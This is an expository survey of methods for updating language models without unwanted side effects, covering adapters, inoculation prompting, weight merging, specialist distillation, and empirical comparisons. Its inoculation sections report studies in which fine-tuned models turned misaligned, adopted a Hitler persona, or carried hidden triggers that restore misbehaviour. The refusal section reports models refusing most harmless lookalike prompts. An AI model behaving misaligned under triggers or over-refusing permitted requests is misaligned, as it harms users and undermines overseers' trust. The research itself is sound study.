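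The protection is only indirect, though. $W_{\text{new}}$ is still trained on just 50 nearby unchanged examples, and the old labels do little to teach the shared layers to distinguish construction queries from ice queries, since both had the same command. The model has to learn most of that distinction from the 100 new examples.

The extra parameters take almost no compute compared with the full training run. A final layer that scores an opening bracket for each of TOP's 61 commands and arguments, plus a closing bracket, needs about 16,000 parameters in a model of 100 million. Developers also only need to know which dataset each example came from and which old queries are clearly unaffected, not which old labels are outdated. Repeated updates make this approach harder, because the examples from one update may be partly outdated by the next, and they would then need their own final layer.

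### What could serve as a head in a language model?

A language model also has a final layer, which scores every token in its vocabulary. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose final layer turns 4,096 numbers into scores for 196,608 tokens, which takes about 805 million weights. A second copy for the new behaviour would add only about 0.3% to a model of 250 billion parameters. But the final layer is probably a poor place to separate two behaviours, because a decision such as whether to decline a request develops over many layers and affects many tokens. Adapters inside the model or text in the prompt are more natural ways to separate them.

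An adapter can hold the new behaviour while a router decides when to use it. For a LoRA adapter with matrices $A$ and $B$, the output of a layer becomes

$$W h + g(x)\,B A h$$

where the router's output, $g(x)$, lies between 0 and 1. When it is 0, the model gives exactly the answer it gave before the update. The image-recognition method SemReWrite works in a similar way.

With such a design, the side effects depend on the router's mistakes. Suppose that 2% of requests should get the new behaviour, and that the router sends 95% of these to the adapter, along with 3% of the others. Then 1.9% of all requests reach the adapter correctly and 2.9% reach it by mistake. These mistakes do less harm if the adapter was also trained on similar requests for which the behaviour should stay the same. Unlike the discarded head, the router and the adapter must remain in the deployed model.

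Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, do the reverse and give the *unwanted* behaviour its own parameters, which they then discard. In one test, they wanted Qwen2.5-7B to learn to answer in French from a dataset of harmful extreme-sports advice written in French, without becoming generally harmful. They trained a LoRA adapter on ordinary conversations rewritten to be badly misaligned, froze it, and left it attached while they trained a second adapter on the French advice. Because the first adapter already made the model harmful, the second had less harmfulness to learn. They then removed the first adapter, which serves much the same purpose as the discarded head.

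Control experiments support this explanation. A frozen adapter with random weights gave no protection, and one trained on an unrelated trait gave much less than one trained on the relevant trait. An adapter trained on a different collection of text worked about as well as one trained on the same questions.

In nine tests with several model families, these adapters gave a better average trade-off between learning the wanted trait and avoiding the unwanted one than any of the four alternatives. The confidence intervals were wide, so the size of the advantage is unclear. The plain version suppressed the unwanted trait most strongly but also weakened the wanted one. Adding a gate that adjusts the frozen adapter for each input kept more of the wanted trait but suppressed the unwanted one less.

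A KL penalty on neutral text did worst in these tests, although it worked well for Azarbal and colleagues, who wanted a narrow behaviour to stay narrow. Riché and colleagues wanted a trait such as answering in French to spread to every conversation, and a penalty on all change outside the training data hinders that spread.

### Marking which behaviour an example shows

A tag is text in the prompt that distinguishes the two kinds of example, and it requires no change to the model. If every old example is tagged, the model can learn separate proportions of old and new labels for tagged and untagged queries. In the traffic update, the new label makes up 0.5% of labels across all changed queries but 100% across the untagged ones. Like using separate heads, tagging requires knowing only which dataset each example came from. But the model has to learn to use the tag, whereas separate heads divide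 the examples by construction.

An early version for language models is conditional training. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 124 million parameters from scratch on 1.95 million documents. They used a classifier to score each sentence for toxicity and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. Text generated from the good marker had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary training. Unlike deleting the toxic sentences, this method meant the model could still learn grammar and facts from them. Conditional training also worked better than training on unmarked text and correcting the model afterwards.

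*Inoculation prompting*, which two groups published in October 2025, applies the idea to fine-tuning, using an ordinary instruction as the tag. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to an update with contradictory data. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions, half answered in Spanish and half in French. The model answered other questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%, close to the proportions in the data. They then trained another model with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" added to the Spanish half only. When tested without any instruction, this model reliably answered in French. Tagging the French half instead produced a model that answered in Spanish.

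So when one half of a contradictory dataset was tagged, the model learned its default behaviour from the other half. The conditions were favourable, because the two halves were equal in size and the model already knew what the instruction meant. The traffic update has almost 200 tagged examples for each untagged one, and a model might well learn the old label for unfamiliar queries whether or not the tag is present. None of the inoculation work described here tested such a ratio.

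Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the unwanted behaviour less surprising. If the prompt already asks for Spanish, a Spanish answer has a low loss, so the gradient does little to make the model speak Spanish in general. The wording therefore matters. An instruction that described the fault in insecure code worked against the broad misalignment that follows training on that code, but a nearly identical instruction that didn't mention the fault did not.

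In a second paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that the instructions that best produced the unwanted behaviour before training were generally the best at preventing it afterwards. The correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases they checked, but did not hold in the fifth because the base model did not follow instructions. Small changes in wording can also matter. In a test of whether a model agrees with users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

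A meaningless tag can also work if the training data include contrasting examples with and without it. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 insecure programs whose prompts contained an arbitrary trigger and 6,000 secure ones without it. The model gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present and normal ones otherwise. The same kind of trigger had no effect as an inoculation when it appeared on every training example, because there were no examples without it for contrast. In an update, the old data and the new examples provide that contrast, so a plain version number might be enough.

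O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, gave a new token a meaning before using it as a tag. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that behave badly only in a "quarantine" mode. They then fine-tuned it on risky advice marked as belonging to that mode. Without the mark, it gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model not trained on the documents, and its rate of broader misalignment was 17%, compared with 41%. However, an ordinary inoculation prompt did at least as well, and the benefit did not appear reliably in models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters.

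Deployed models also use tags for behaviours that developers want to keep available. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a family of open-weight models, describes three levels of reasoning effort. The developers trained specialist models for these levels, using a different length penalty for each level. Markers in the response distinguish answers with reasoning from those without, and a fixed instruction at the start of the prompt selects the highest level.

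### Where the switch leaks

Discarding a head removes the part of the model that gave the old labels, but a tag leaves the old behaviour in the weights, and anything resembling the tag may bring it back. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model behaved much better without that instruction, but misaligned answers returned under harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". These instructions did not cause misalignment in the original model.

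An instruction with the opposite meaning can also trigger the trained behaviour. In another test, the training data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, and the researchers added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without this inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when the question used a particular format from the training data. Inoculation almost eliminated this in nine of ten runs, but restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers. Results varied widely between runs, and with a different inoculation prompt, only instructions very close to it brought the persona back.

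Training a model on its own answers can tie the new behaviour more closely to the instruction used in training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions when instructed to. When another model had written the training answers, restoring the instruction led GPT-4.1 to give misaligned replies to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the rate was 11.6%, and similar or opposite instructions no longer had any effect. Using the model's own answers also helped with DeepSeek-V3.1 but not with Qwen3-32B.

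A model can even learn to change its behaviour with context when nobody designed the data to teach this. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard test questions were misaligned, but 25% were when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. The ordinary examples had taught the model to behave well in contexts that looked like ordinary conversation. Replay could hide an unwanted side effect of an update in the same way.

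Inoculation adapters leak less because the developers remove the part that carried the unwanted trait. In three tests where inoculation prompts left hidden triggers, Riché and colleagues found no new triggers with the plain version of their adapter. The version with gates on both adapters left some, though they were weaker than those from prompts.

The likely danger in an update is that the model gives an old answer when a request happens to resemble the tagged old data. A random version number in the tag should appear in fewer real requests than a phrase such as "road conditions", and developers can block users from entering a special token. Neither measure helps if the model has learned to give old answers in response to some other feature of the old data.

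### Adding and averaging weights

Merging gives the new behaviour its own parameters during training and then folds them into the old model. The difference between the fine-tuned weights and the starting weights is called a *task vector*:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{start}}$$

Developers add it back with a weight $\omega$ of their choice:

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{start}} + \omega\,\tau$$

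Setting $\omega = 1$ gives the fine-tuned model, and $\omega = 0$ gives the old one. Values in between give a partial update, and a negative value subtracts a behaviour, as in the unlearning methods described earlier. Developers combine updates by adding several task vectors to the same starting weights.

A classifier with only two weights shows why a partial update can help. Suppose it labels a query as traffic when its score is above zero, and that the construction query's score equals the first weight and the ice query's score equals the second. The old weights are $(-1, -1)$, so both queries come out as road conditions. Fine-tuning on traffic examples changes the weights to $(2, 0.5)$. The construction query is now right, but the ice query has become a negative flip. The task vector is $(3, 1.5)$, and adding half of it to the old weights gives

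$$(-1, -1) + 0.5 \times (3, 1.5) = (0.5, -0.25)$$

Now both queries get the correct label. Any $\omega$ between one third and two thirds would work, because fine-tuning pushed the construction query further past its threshold than the ice query. If fine-tuning had raised the second weight to 3 instead, the ice query would flip before the construction query, and no value of $\omega$ would give both the correct label. Merging can undo a weak side effect of a strong change, but it doesn't use any information about which inputs were supposed to change.

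Schumann and colleagues applied this to updates of text classifiers in 2023. Their method, backward-compatible weight interpolation, starts from the old model, trains it on the old and new data together, and then takes a weighted average:

$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{old}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

This is the task-vector formula with $\omega = 1-\alpha$. The experiments used voice commands, banking questions and news articles, with either more data for existing classes or new classes added. The table shows accuracy, then the negative flip rate as a share of all test inputs, both in percent.

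| Update | Retrained from the pretrained model | Retrained from the old model | Interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice commands, more data | 83.4 / 3.3 | 83.2 / 2.8 | 83.4 / 1.4 |
| Banking, more data | 86.2 / 3.0 | 86.3 / 1.6 | 85.5 / 0.8 |
| News, more data | 88.0 / 3.4 | 88.3 / 2.4 | 88.0 / 1.5 |
| Voice commands, new classes | 83.9 / 3.2 | 83.8 / 2.4 | 83.2 / 1.4 |
| Banking, new classes | 86.5 / 2.8 | 86.3 / 1.8 | 86.0 / 1.0 |
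| News, one new class | 87.9 / 3.5 | 87.9 / 4.2 | 87.6 / 3.6 |

Schumann and colleagues report that interpolation gave up to three times fewer negative flips at the same accuracy. In five of the six updates, it produced less than half the rate of negative flips that full retraining did, though part of that gain came from starting with the old model. Interpolation did not help when they added a class of news.

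Interpolation worked only because the new model had started from the old one. A model halfway between two good deep networks can be worse than either. When a model was retrained from the pretrained weights instead, it ended up about three times as far from the old model, and the points between the two had high loss and low accuracy.

Developers can choose $\alpha$ after training by testing a few values, without retraining. Averaging several new models before interpolating reduced the flips further. With 16 models, the flip rate for voice commands with more data fell from 1.4% to 0.7%, but this took 16 times as much training.

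Accuracy on the new classes dropped rapidly towards zero once the old weights dominated the average, which limits how far interpolation can go. The old data also contained no outdated labels, so these tests show how merging reduces accidental changes after a successful update. Merging could not fix an update in which contradictory examples had kept the new model from learning the change.

*Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) uses merging as a first step. It merges the weights of five specialist versions of one vision-language model, built for tasks such as reading text in images and operating software. The merged model then learns further from the specialists. The merge is again possible because all five come from the same starting model.

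### Training specialists and distilling them into one model

Many developers of open-weight models now train a whole separate model for each skill. They train these specialists from the same starting model, then use them as teachers for a single student, a method called *multi-teacher on-policy distillation*. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes the method as a way to address a "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill makes others worse.

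The procedure has three stages:

1. Fine-tune a general model on examples of many kinds.
2. Make a copy for each domain, such as mathematics, coding or safety, and train most of these copies with reinforcement learning on that domain alone.
3. Let the general model answer prompts from every domain, and have the specialist for each prompt's domain give feedback on every token.

For a token $y_t$ that the student wrote in answer to a prompt $x$, the feedback is

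$$\hat{A}_t = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. If the student gave the token a probability of 0.2 and the specialist would have given it 0.5, the feedback is $\log 2.5$, or about 0.92, and training makes the token more likely. If the specialist would have given it only 0.05, the feedback is about −1.39 and training makes it less likely. The student thus learns from its own answers, as in self-distillation, but from a separately trained teacher.

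The MiMo report gives scores for the student before and after this stage, and for the best teacher available for each test. The table shows seven of the twelve tests.

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
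| Hard user prompts (Arena-Hard) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 54.1 |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 84.9 | 84.9 | 84.3 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |
| Finding information online (BrowseComp) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

Distillation made the see-saw much smaller but did not remove it. According to the report, the method preserves the peak performance of the strongest teacher in every domain, and the table mostly supports this for mathematics and coding. But creative writing fell by 3.9 points, even though the best available teacher was the student itself. On the search test, the student gained only about a third of the specialist's advantage.

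Other reports give similar reasons for the practice. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning on several domains at once must reconcile competing updates, while training on one after another may make the result depend on the order. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a switch to specialists after balancing the domains in joint reinforcement learning proved difficult. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that distillation entirely replaced the mixed reinforcement-learning stage used for the previous model. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) keeps sequential training but adds a round of distillation partway through to limit the loss of earlier skills, followed by four more stages of reinforcement learning.

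The number of specialist teachers varies from four in MNN-Pocket to seven in *Motif 3* (2026) and twelve in Solar Open 2. Solar's twelve teachers have 250 billion parameters each and do not fit on the accelerators together, so its developers kept them in ordinary memory, loaded them one at a time, and grouped the examples by teacher to reduce swapping. Each example goes to a single teacher, so adding teachers does not increase teacher computation per batch.

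Using separate teachers doesn't prevent their feedback from conflicting in the student, which still has one set of weights. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) tested the standard method on Qwen3.5 models of three sizes. A student taught by several specialists did no better on average than one taught by the best single specialist, and it gained little of the mathematics specialist's advantage. Rescaling each domain's feedback by how widely it varied recovered most of that advantage, mainly by reducing the instruction-following feedback that had been overwhelming the rest. *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) has specialists from other domains assess the same answers, then uses their feedback to limit training steps that would damage their domains.

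For a small update, a team could use two teachers: a copy fine-tuned on the new examples for the changed inputs, and the unmodified old model for everything else. The old model's feedback on the student's own answers would then serve as replay. But the team would need a way to assign each prompt to a teacher. The developers of these models can rely on the dataset each prompt came from, because mathematics problems and programming tasks come from different collections. The construction query and the ice query come from the same dataset. If the construction query goes to the old model, that teacher will reinforce the road-condition label and reintroduce the contradiction.

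The form of the feedback also matters more when an update replaces an answer than when it adds a skill. *Motif 3* uses only the teacher's probability for the token the student wrote. If the student almost always writes the old answer, this feedback can make the old answer less likely but rarely identifies the new one directly. *DeepSeek-V4* instead compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). That comparison includes the new answer from the first step, even if the student has never produced it.

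## Which method holds up best when language models are given new skills?

Four studies published since the 2020 parser experiment have compared direct mixing, fine-tuning, merging or prompting on the same language models. *Replay on Demand* (2026) makes a similar comparison for models that continue pretraining on legal text or German. In most of the four studies, the new examples add a skill and don't contradict the old data, so forgetting is the main danger and direct mixing should do much better than it did with the parser.

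### Science, code and refusals in Llama 2

In *Merge to Learn*, Morrison, Smith and colleagues (2024) added three skills to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had already learned to follow instructions: understanding scientific papers, writing code and refusing harmful requests. The old data was a set of 275,000 general instructions with answers, from which the researchers had removed most examples of the three skills. The new sets were much larger than a typical update, with 61,000 examples for science, 66,000 for refusals and 157,000 for code.

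They compared three methods. For fine-tuning, they trained the instruction-following model on the new examples alone. For direct mixing, they went back to the pretrained Llama 2 and trained it on the old and new data together. For merging, they trained the pretrained model on the new skill only, then added a fraction of the resulting task vector to the instruction-following model. The table shows the version of each method that did best on science. The general score is an average over five tests.

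| Method | General | Science | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 49.9 | 27.9 | |
| Fine-tuning | 33.7 | 40.6 | 1,005 |
| Direct mixing | 50.6 | 37.8 | 11,766 |
| Merging | 47.1 | 38.2 | 479 |

The science examples do not contradict the general instructions, and direct mixing taught the skill without lowering general performance. Fine-tuning taught slightly more but lowered the overall score on the general tests by 16 points. About 70% of that loss came from AlpacaEval, which tests open-ended replies. The AlpacaEval score fell from 74.2 to 17.0, while the MMLU score fell only from 49.6 to 46.0. Extracting facts from a paper requires a very different kind of answer from an open-ended request, so the model had probably learned the form of the science answers and used it there too, much as Qwen2.5-7B did after training on chemistry questions.

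The step counts overstate how much training merging would save in a single run. Morrison and colleagues trained five models with fine-tuning and five with direct mixing, each on a different amount of science data, and each method's count includes all five. With merging, they could try five weights on one trained model. A single run on all the science data would take 479 steps with either merging or fine-tuning, and about 2,600 with direct mixing.

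Merging did less well on code. Comparing the version of each method that best balanced general and coding scores, merging improved coding by 33%, direct mixing by 51% and fine-tuning by 52%. Fine-tuning on code lowered the general score by only 8%, compared with 32% for science and 40% for refusals, so how much the model forgot depended heavily on the new data.

Fine-tuning also used no replay in this comparison. In a separate test, the researchers fine-tuned the instruction-following model on science plus an equal amount of general data, then added part of the resulting change back to the original model. This preserved more general ability and taught more science than the same procedure with science data alone.

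### Harmless requests that look harmful

In the refusal experiment, the nearby unchanged inputs are safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. A test called XSTest includes these alongside unsafe prompts that a model should refuse. Refusing one of these safe prompts is an *exaggerated refusal*. The new data paired harmful prompts with refusals but included no harmless prompts with ordinary answers, so it did not show the model when not to refuse.

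The next table shows what happened when Morrison and colleagues added all three skills at once. The first two columns are percentages of XSTest prompts.

| Method | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts answered | General | Science | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 69.0 | 99.2 | 49.9 | 27.8 | 37.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 16.0 | 40.3 | 37.9 | 58.2 |
| Direct mixing | 100.0 | 37.2 | 50.1 | 39.2 | 57.9 |
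| Merging | 86.0 | 93.2 | 51.1 | 26.6 | 45.3 |

After direct mixing, the parser handled nearby unchanged inputs almost as well as before, but it had hardly learned the change. The language model learned to refuse every unsafe prompt, so few of the old examples can have contradicted the refusals. But it also refused 63% of the safe prompts, evidently because the old data had too few harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Its general score stayed at 50.1 despite these mistaken refusals.

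Merging did far less damage, partly because it applied a weaker update. The researchers had no separate data for choosing the merging weight, so they set it to the ratio of new to old examples, which was 0.24 for refusals. The merged model still answered 14% of the unsafe prompts.

Using less refusal data did not stop direct mixing from causing exaggerated refusals, though. Among five mixtures with different amounts of refusal data, the one that best balanced safety and exaggerated refusals answered about 60% of the safe prompts and had a safety score of 94. The best merged model answered about 93% but had a safety score of 87. Adding safe prompts that resemble harmful ones to the new examples would probably help every method, but the study did not test this.

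Merging all three skills left the science score below its starting point. Merging the skills in pairs showed that the drop came from combining the refusal and code vectors. Each alone lowered science by only 2 or 3 points, but together they lowered it from 27.8 to 18.8. Adding the science vector to that pair raised the score by 7.8 points, about as much as the 7.0 points it added to the original model, so the science update still worked but started from a lower score. TIES and DARE, two merging methods designed to reduce this kind of interference, gave science scores of 28.0 and 24.7.

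The merged model's general score also doesn't show where the model got worse. It lost 7 points on a reasoning test and 5 on school mathematics, but a gain of almost 18 points on TruthfulQA offset these losses.

All these results come from one model, released in 2023, that had not been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Such training could change how well a task vector from the pretrained model fits.

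### Thirteen models for customer support

Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026), who work at the company Dialpad, trained thirteen newer models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and tested them on eight customer-support tasks in *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?*. The tasks included identifying what a customer wants, summarising a conversation and listing the follow-up work from a call. Four of the datasets are public, and four come from Dialpad's own calls.

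Each task has its own prompt, so no example contradicts another. The main comparison was between specialist models, each trained on one task, and a joint model trained on either all four public tasks or all four company tasks. On the public tasks, the specialists scored 1.2 points higher on average and at most 2.8 points higher. On the company tasks, they scored 0.9 points higher on average, though joint training was better for four of the thirteen models. The only large gap was for Qwen3-1.7B, whose specialists averaged 64.5 while the joint model averaged 58.0. Most of that gap came from one task, classifying how a call ended. Larger models did not have consistently smaller gaps.

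Adding the tasks one at a time worked much worse. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, trained on the four public tasks in the order of the columns. The intent classification column gives the percentage of exact matches. The other columns give ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | Intent classification | Question answering | Dialogue summaries | Chatbot responses |
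|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7 | 49.0 | 38.2 | 29.4 |
| One specialist per task | 99.5 | 39.6 | 53.0 | 42.3 |
| Joint training | 97.7 | 39.8 | 52.6 | 42.1 |
| In sequence, full fine-tuning | 25.9 | 21.0 | 48.4 | 42.4 |
| In sequence, LoRA | 78.6 | 30.9 | 47.4 | 39.6 |

With full fine-tuning, training on the three later tasks cut the intent classification score to 25.9%, far below the 89.7% the model scored before any training. With LoRA, the score was 78.6%, still below that of the untrained model. The order of the tasks also mattered a great deal. When Laskar and colleagues reversed it, intent classification came last and scored 98.9%, while chatbot responses came first and ended at 27.4.

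Question answering got worse even in the specialist. Its training set had only 200 simulated examples, whereas experts wrote the test answers in a different style.

A second sequence, with Qwen3.5-9B on the company tasks, comes close to the fair test of LoRA that the earlier experiments lacked. Full fine-tuning and LoRA learned the last task about equally well, scoring 59.5 and 60.0. On the first task, full fine-tuning ended 15 points below its specialist and LoRA 7 points below its own. LoRA scored 6 and 11 points higher than full fine-tuning on the two tasks in between. This is good evidence that LoRA can forget less without learning less, but the training settings were fixed, and a gentler setting might have narrowed the gap.

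Merging helped repair specialists that had become worse at other tasks. For example, the specialist for call outcomes had learned to reply with only a label and scored below 5 on every writing task. In models with at least 4 billion parameters, averaging specialists equally with their original models raised scores on tasks they had not trained on by 7 to 16 points and lowered scores on their own tasks by at most 2.6 points. The smallest model lost almost 10 points on its own company tasks, so merging is riskier for small models.

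A model merged from several specialists scored lower than one trained jointly, and merging four specialists instead of three did not improve the average score.

Five of the eight tasks are scored with ROUGE-1, which does not measure whether a reply is correct. But a language-model judge also scored the two main approaches similarly for Qwen3-8B, giving the specialists 4.11 out of 5 and the joint model 4.14 on the public writing tasks. All the data are in English, and the scores cover only customer-support tasks, so they do not show what happened to the models' other abilities.

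### Reasoning in the user's language

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and most reason in English whatever language the user writes in. In *Building Multilingual Bridges*, Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026) tried to teach Tiny Aya, a model with 3.35 billion parameters, to reason in the language of the prompt. They compared methods using about 1.7 million English problems with English reasoning and up to 5,000 translated examples in each of ten other languages.

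These examples do not contradict each other, because the prompt and the reasoning are always in the same language. The update still has to change an existing tendency. A model trained only on English reasoning reasoned in the user's language just 13% of the time. It had learned to reason in English when prompts were in other languages, although it had seen no examples of this.

The researchers compared three ways of combining the data: mixing everything from the start, training a model to reason in English first and then continuing with the other languages, and merging five regional specialist models, each trained on English and two other languages.

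Merging gave the best accuracy, but the merged model reasoned almost entirely in English. Mofakhami and colleagues suggest that averaging cancels what each specialist had learned about matching the prompt's language. Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose specialist $i$ changes the starting weights by $c + d_i$, where $c$ is the change that all five share and $d_i$ is specific to its region. The average is then

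$$\theta = \theta_{\text{start}} + c + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} d_i$$

All five specialists learned to reason in English, so that change keeps its full strength, but only the European specialist learned about German prompts, so that change shrinks to a fifth.

Sequential training had the opposite result. The model was the best at reasoning in the user's language but lost accuracy, as one would expect if the second stage made it forget some of its English training. Direct mixing fell between the other two methods on both measures.

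The methods also failed differently on languages that had no reasoning examples. After mixing, the model usually reasoned in English, while after sequential training it could switch to another language from the later stage. Someone writing in Spanish might then get reasoning in a language they had never used. Switching to English is more predictable, so developers can check for it.

Mixing did better with broader data. On school mathematics in languages without reasoning examples, models reasoned in the user's language 14% of the time when trained on English and one other language, 35% with two others and 60% with ten. Adding ordinary multilingual instructions without reasoning also helped. In a separate experiment, raising their share from zero to 10% increased how often the model reasoned in the user's language from 46% to 89% on those languages, and accuracy from 49% to 67%. A share of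 20% to 30% worked best, and at around 40% the model began to skip its reasoning.

The same paper tests whether prompting can replace training. Telling another model, Qwen3.5-4B, to think in the language of the prompt raised how often it did so on school mathematics only from 31% to 34%. Writing the first words of its reasoning in that language raised the rate to 94%, but lowered accuracy by about 12 points on both harder mathematics and open-ended writing. Tiny Aya's final version, trained on 45 languages, reasoned in the user's language more than 93% of the time on all six benchmarks. On five of them, it scored within about 3 points of a version that reasons in English, but on the hardest mathematics its accuracy was 11.1%, compared with 18.6% for that version.

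The comparison of mixing, merging and sequential training used only one small model. The reasoning examples were translations, and automatic tools did all the scoring.

### When the right answers move

*Keeping Code-Aware LLMs Fresh* (Sharma, Puri and colleagues, 2025) studies a case in which old answers do go out of date. The model receives a question about a software project and lists the files a developer should open. Developers constantly rename, move and delete files, so an answer that was right a month ago may point to a file that no longer exists.

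The old and new data would have contradicted each other, so before fine-tuning, the researchers used the project's Git history to find which files had changed and dropped every old example that involved one of them. This is much easier than training a classifier to find outdated labels, but it also discards good data, because a file can still be the right answer to a question after someone edits it. The method also depends on a record of what changed, which wouldn't exist for a change in how a chatbot should handle a sensitive question.

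The study compares retraining on the newest version of the project with two options that take less compute. The first is fine-tuning the old model with low-rank adapters on examples about the changes, mixed with different amounts of old data. The second is prompting, which leaves the weights unchanged. A language model first summarises the change to each file in three to five sentences. The prompt then combines the question with the most relevant summaries and an instruction that the summaries override what the model learned in training.

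The table gives results for the open-source projects Flask and Poetry over 100 commits (saved sets of changes) and Pandas over 15. Each pair shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, first for unchanged files and then for changed ones. Where the researchers tried several training schedules, the table uses the one with the best result on changed files.

| Method | Flask | Poetry | Pandas |
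|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 54.3 / 49.2 | 54 / 30 | 42.0 / 30.2 |
| Fine-tuning on new examples only | 56.1 / 52.3 | 53 / 36 | 34.5 / 29.2 |
| Fine-tuning, two old examples per new one | 56.1 / 43.1 | 46 / 32 | 35.4 / 23.0 |
| Fine-tuning, three old examples per new one | 53.7 / 47.7 | 39 / 35 | 33.0 / 29.2 |
| Prompting with summaries | | 34 / 42 | 31.0 / 83.0 |
| Full retraining | 57.3 / 57.8 | 50 / 35 | |

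Prompting was by far the best method for changed files in Pandas, getting 80% to 86% correct over three periods of 15 to 40 commits. Fine-tuning never got above 35%, and over 15 commits it did worse than the unmodified model. However, the test may have favoured prompting. Sharma and colleagues had a language model write questions from summaries of the changes, each naming a changed function or setting. If the test questions came from the same process, a prompt containing the matching summary and file name would nearly reveal the answer.

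On unchanged files in Pandas, prompting scored 21% to 31%, compared with 42% for the old model without summaries. Prompting cannot cause forgetting, because it changes no weights, but it can still disrupt old behaviour. The prompt contains a selection of changed files and an instruction to prefer current information, which may make the model less likely to choose an unchanged file when that is the right answer.

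Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on what users ask. Based on the Pandas figures in the table, prompting beats the old model overall when more than about 17% of questions concern changed files. A system could avoid much of the loss by adding summaries only to questions about changed files, but it would need a reliable way to recognise such questions.

Raw change logs can replace the summaries when little has changed. The logs worked at least as well as the summaries on changed files over ten commits in Flask, but the summaries did better over longer periods in another project, SQLAlchemy.

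### Does any ratio of old to new examples work everywhere?

For the longer Flask update and for Poetry, the best fine-tuned model used no old data. For a shorter Flask update of ten commits, two old examples per new one worked best. Over 40 commits in Pandas, ratios of two, three and four old examples per new one tied for the best score on changed files.

Some of this variation probably comes from the amount of training. In Poetry, the new-only run made 0.8 passes over 300 examples, while the run with four old examples per new one made 1.4 passes over 1,500, almost nine times as much training. Accuracy on unchanged files fell from 53% to 39%. The longer training may explain this drop, since correct old examples seem unlikely to have caused it by themselves. Over 40 commits in Pandas, a gentler schedule at the same two-to-one ratio raised accuracy from 31% to 36% on unchanged files and from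 30% to 35% on changed ones.

In another odd result from the short Flask update, the model correctly answered 23 of 24 questions about changed files with 96 new and 192 old examples, but only seven with 96 of each. It had answered 13 correctly before the update. Sharma and colleagues treat this as evidence against equal shares, but a single failed training run seems at least as likely an explanation. Adding 48 more old examples raised the number of correct answers to 20, and equal shares caused no such collapse in the longer Flask update or in Pandas.

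With only 24 questions, one answer moves the score by more than four points. The best fine-tuned model answered 23 correctly, compared with 21 for prompting with raw change logs. Poetry's tests had 100 questions each, still too few to rank ratios whose scores differ by a few points.

How the new examples were written sometimes mattered more than the ratio. With no old data, Flask examples written from whole files gave 64.3% accuracy on changed files, compared with 52.3% for examples written from summaries. In Poetry, where many files had moved, examples written from summaries did better, at 36% compared with 30%.

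A further test in Poetry used 100 questions for which every correct file had been renamed or deleted. After fine-tuning on new examples only, the model gave an old file name for 78 questions and a new name for none. The main scores don't reflect this because the scoring program uses a lookup table to convert old names to new ones before checking the answers. The fine-tuning examples were about edited and added files, so the model had not learned the new names from them. A deployed system could use the same table to correct the names without any training.

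### What the four comparisons have in common

| Study | Do old and new data contradict? | Training on new examples alone | Training on old and new together | Other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morrison and colleagues | Apparently very little | Learned the skills well but forgot a lot | Learned almost as much and kept general skills, but refused most harmless lookalikes | Merging spared the lookalikes but learned less code, and science suffered when three skills were combined |
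| Laskar and colleagues | No, each task has its own prompt | Lost earlier tasks, less so with LoRA | Nearly matched the specialists | Merging several specialists did worse than joint training |
| Mofakhami and colleagues | No, but the model has a habit of reasoning in English | Best at using the user's language, with lower accuracy | Good balance, with English as the fallback | Merging was accurate but reasoned in English |
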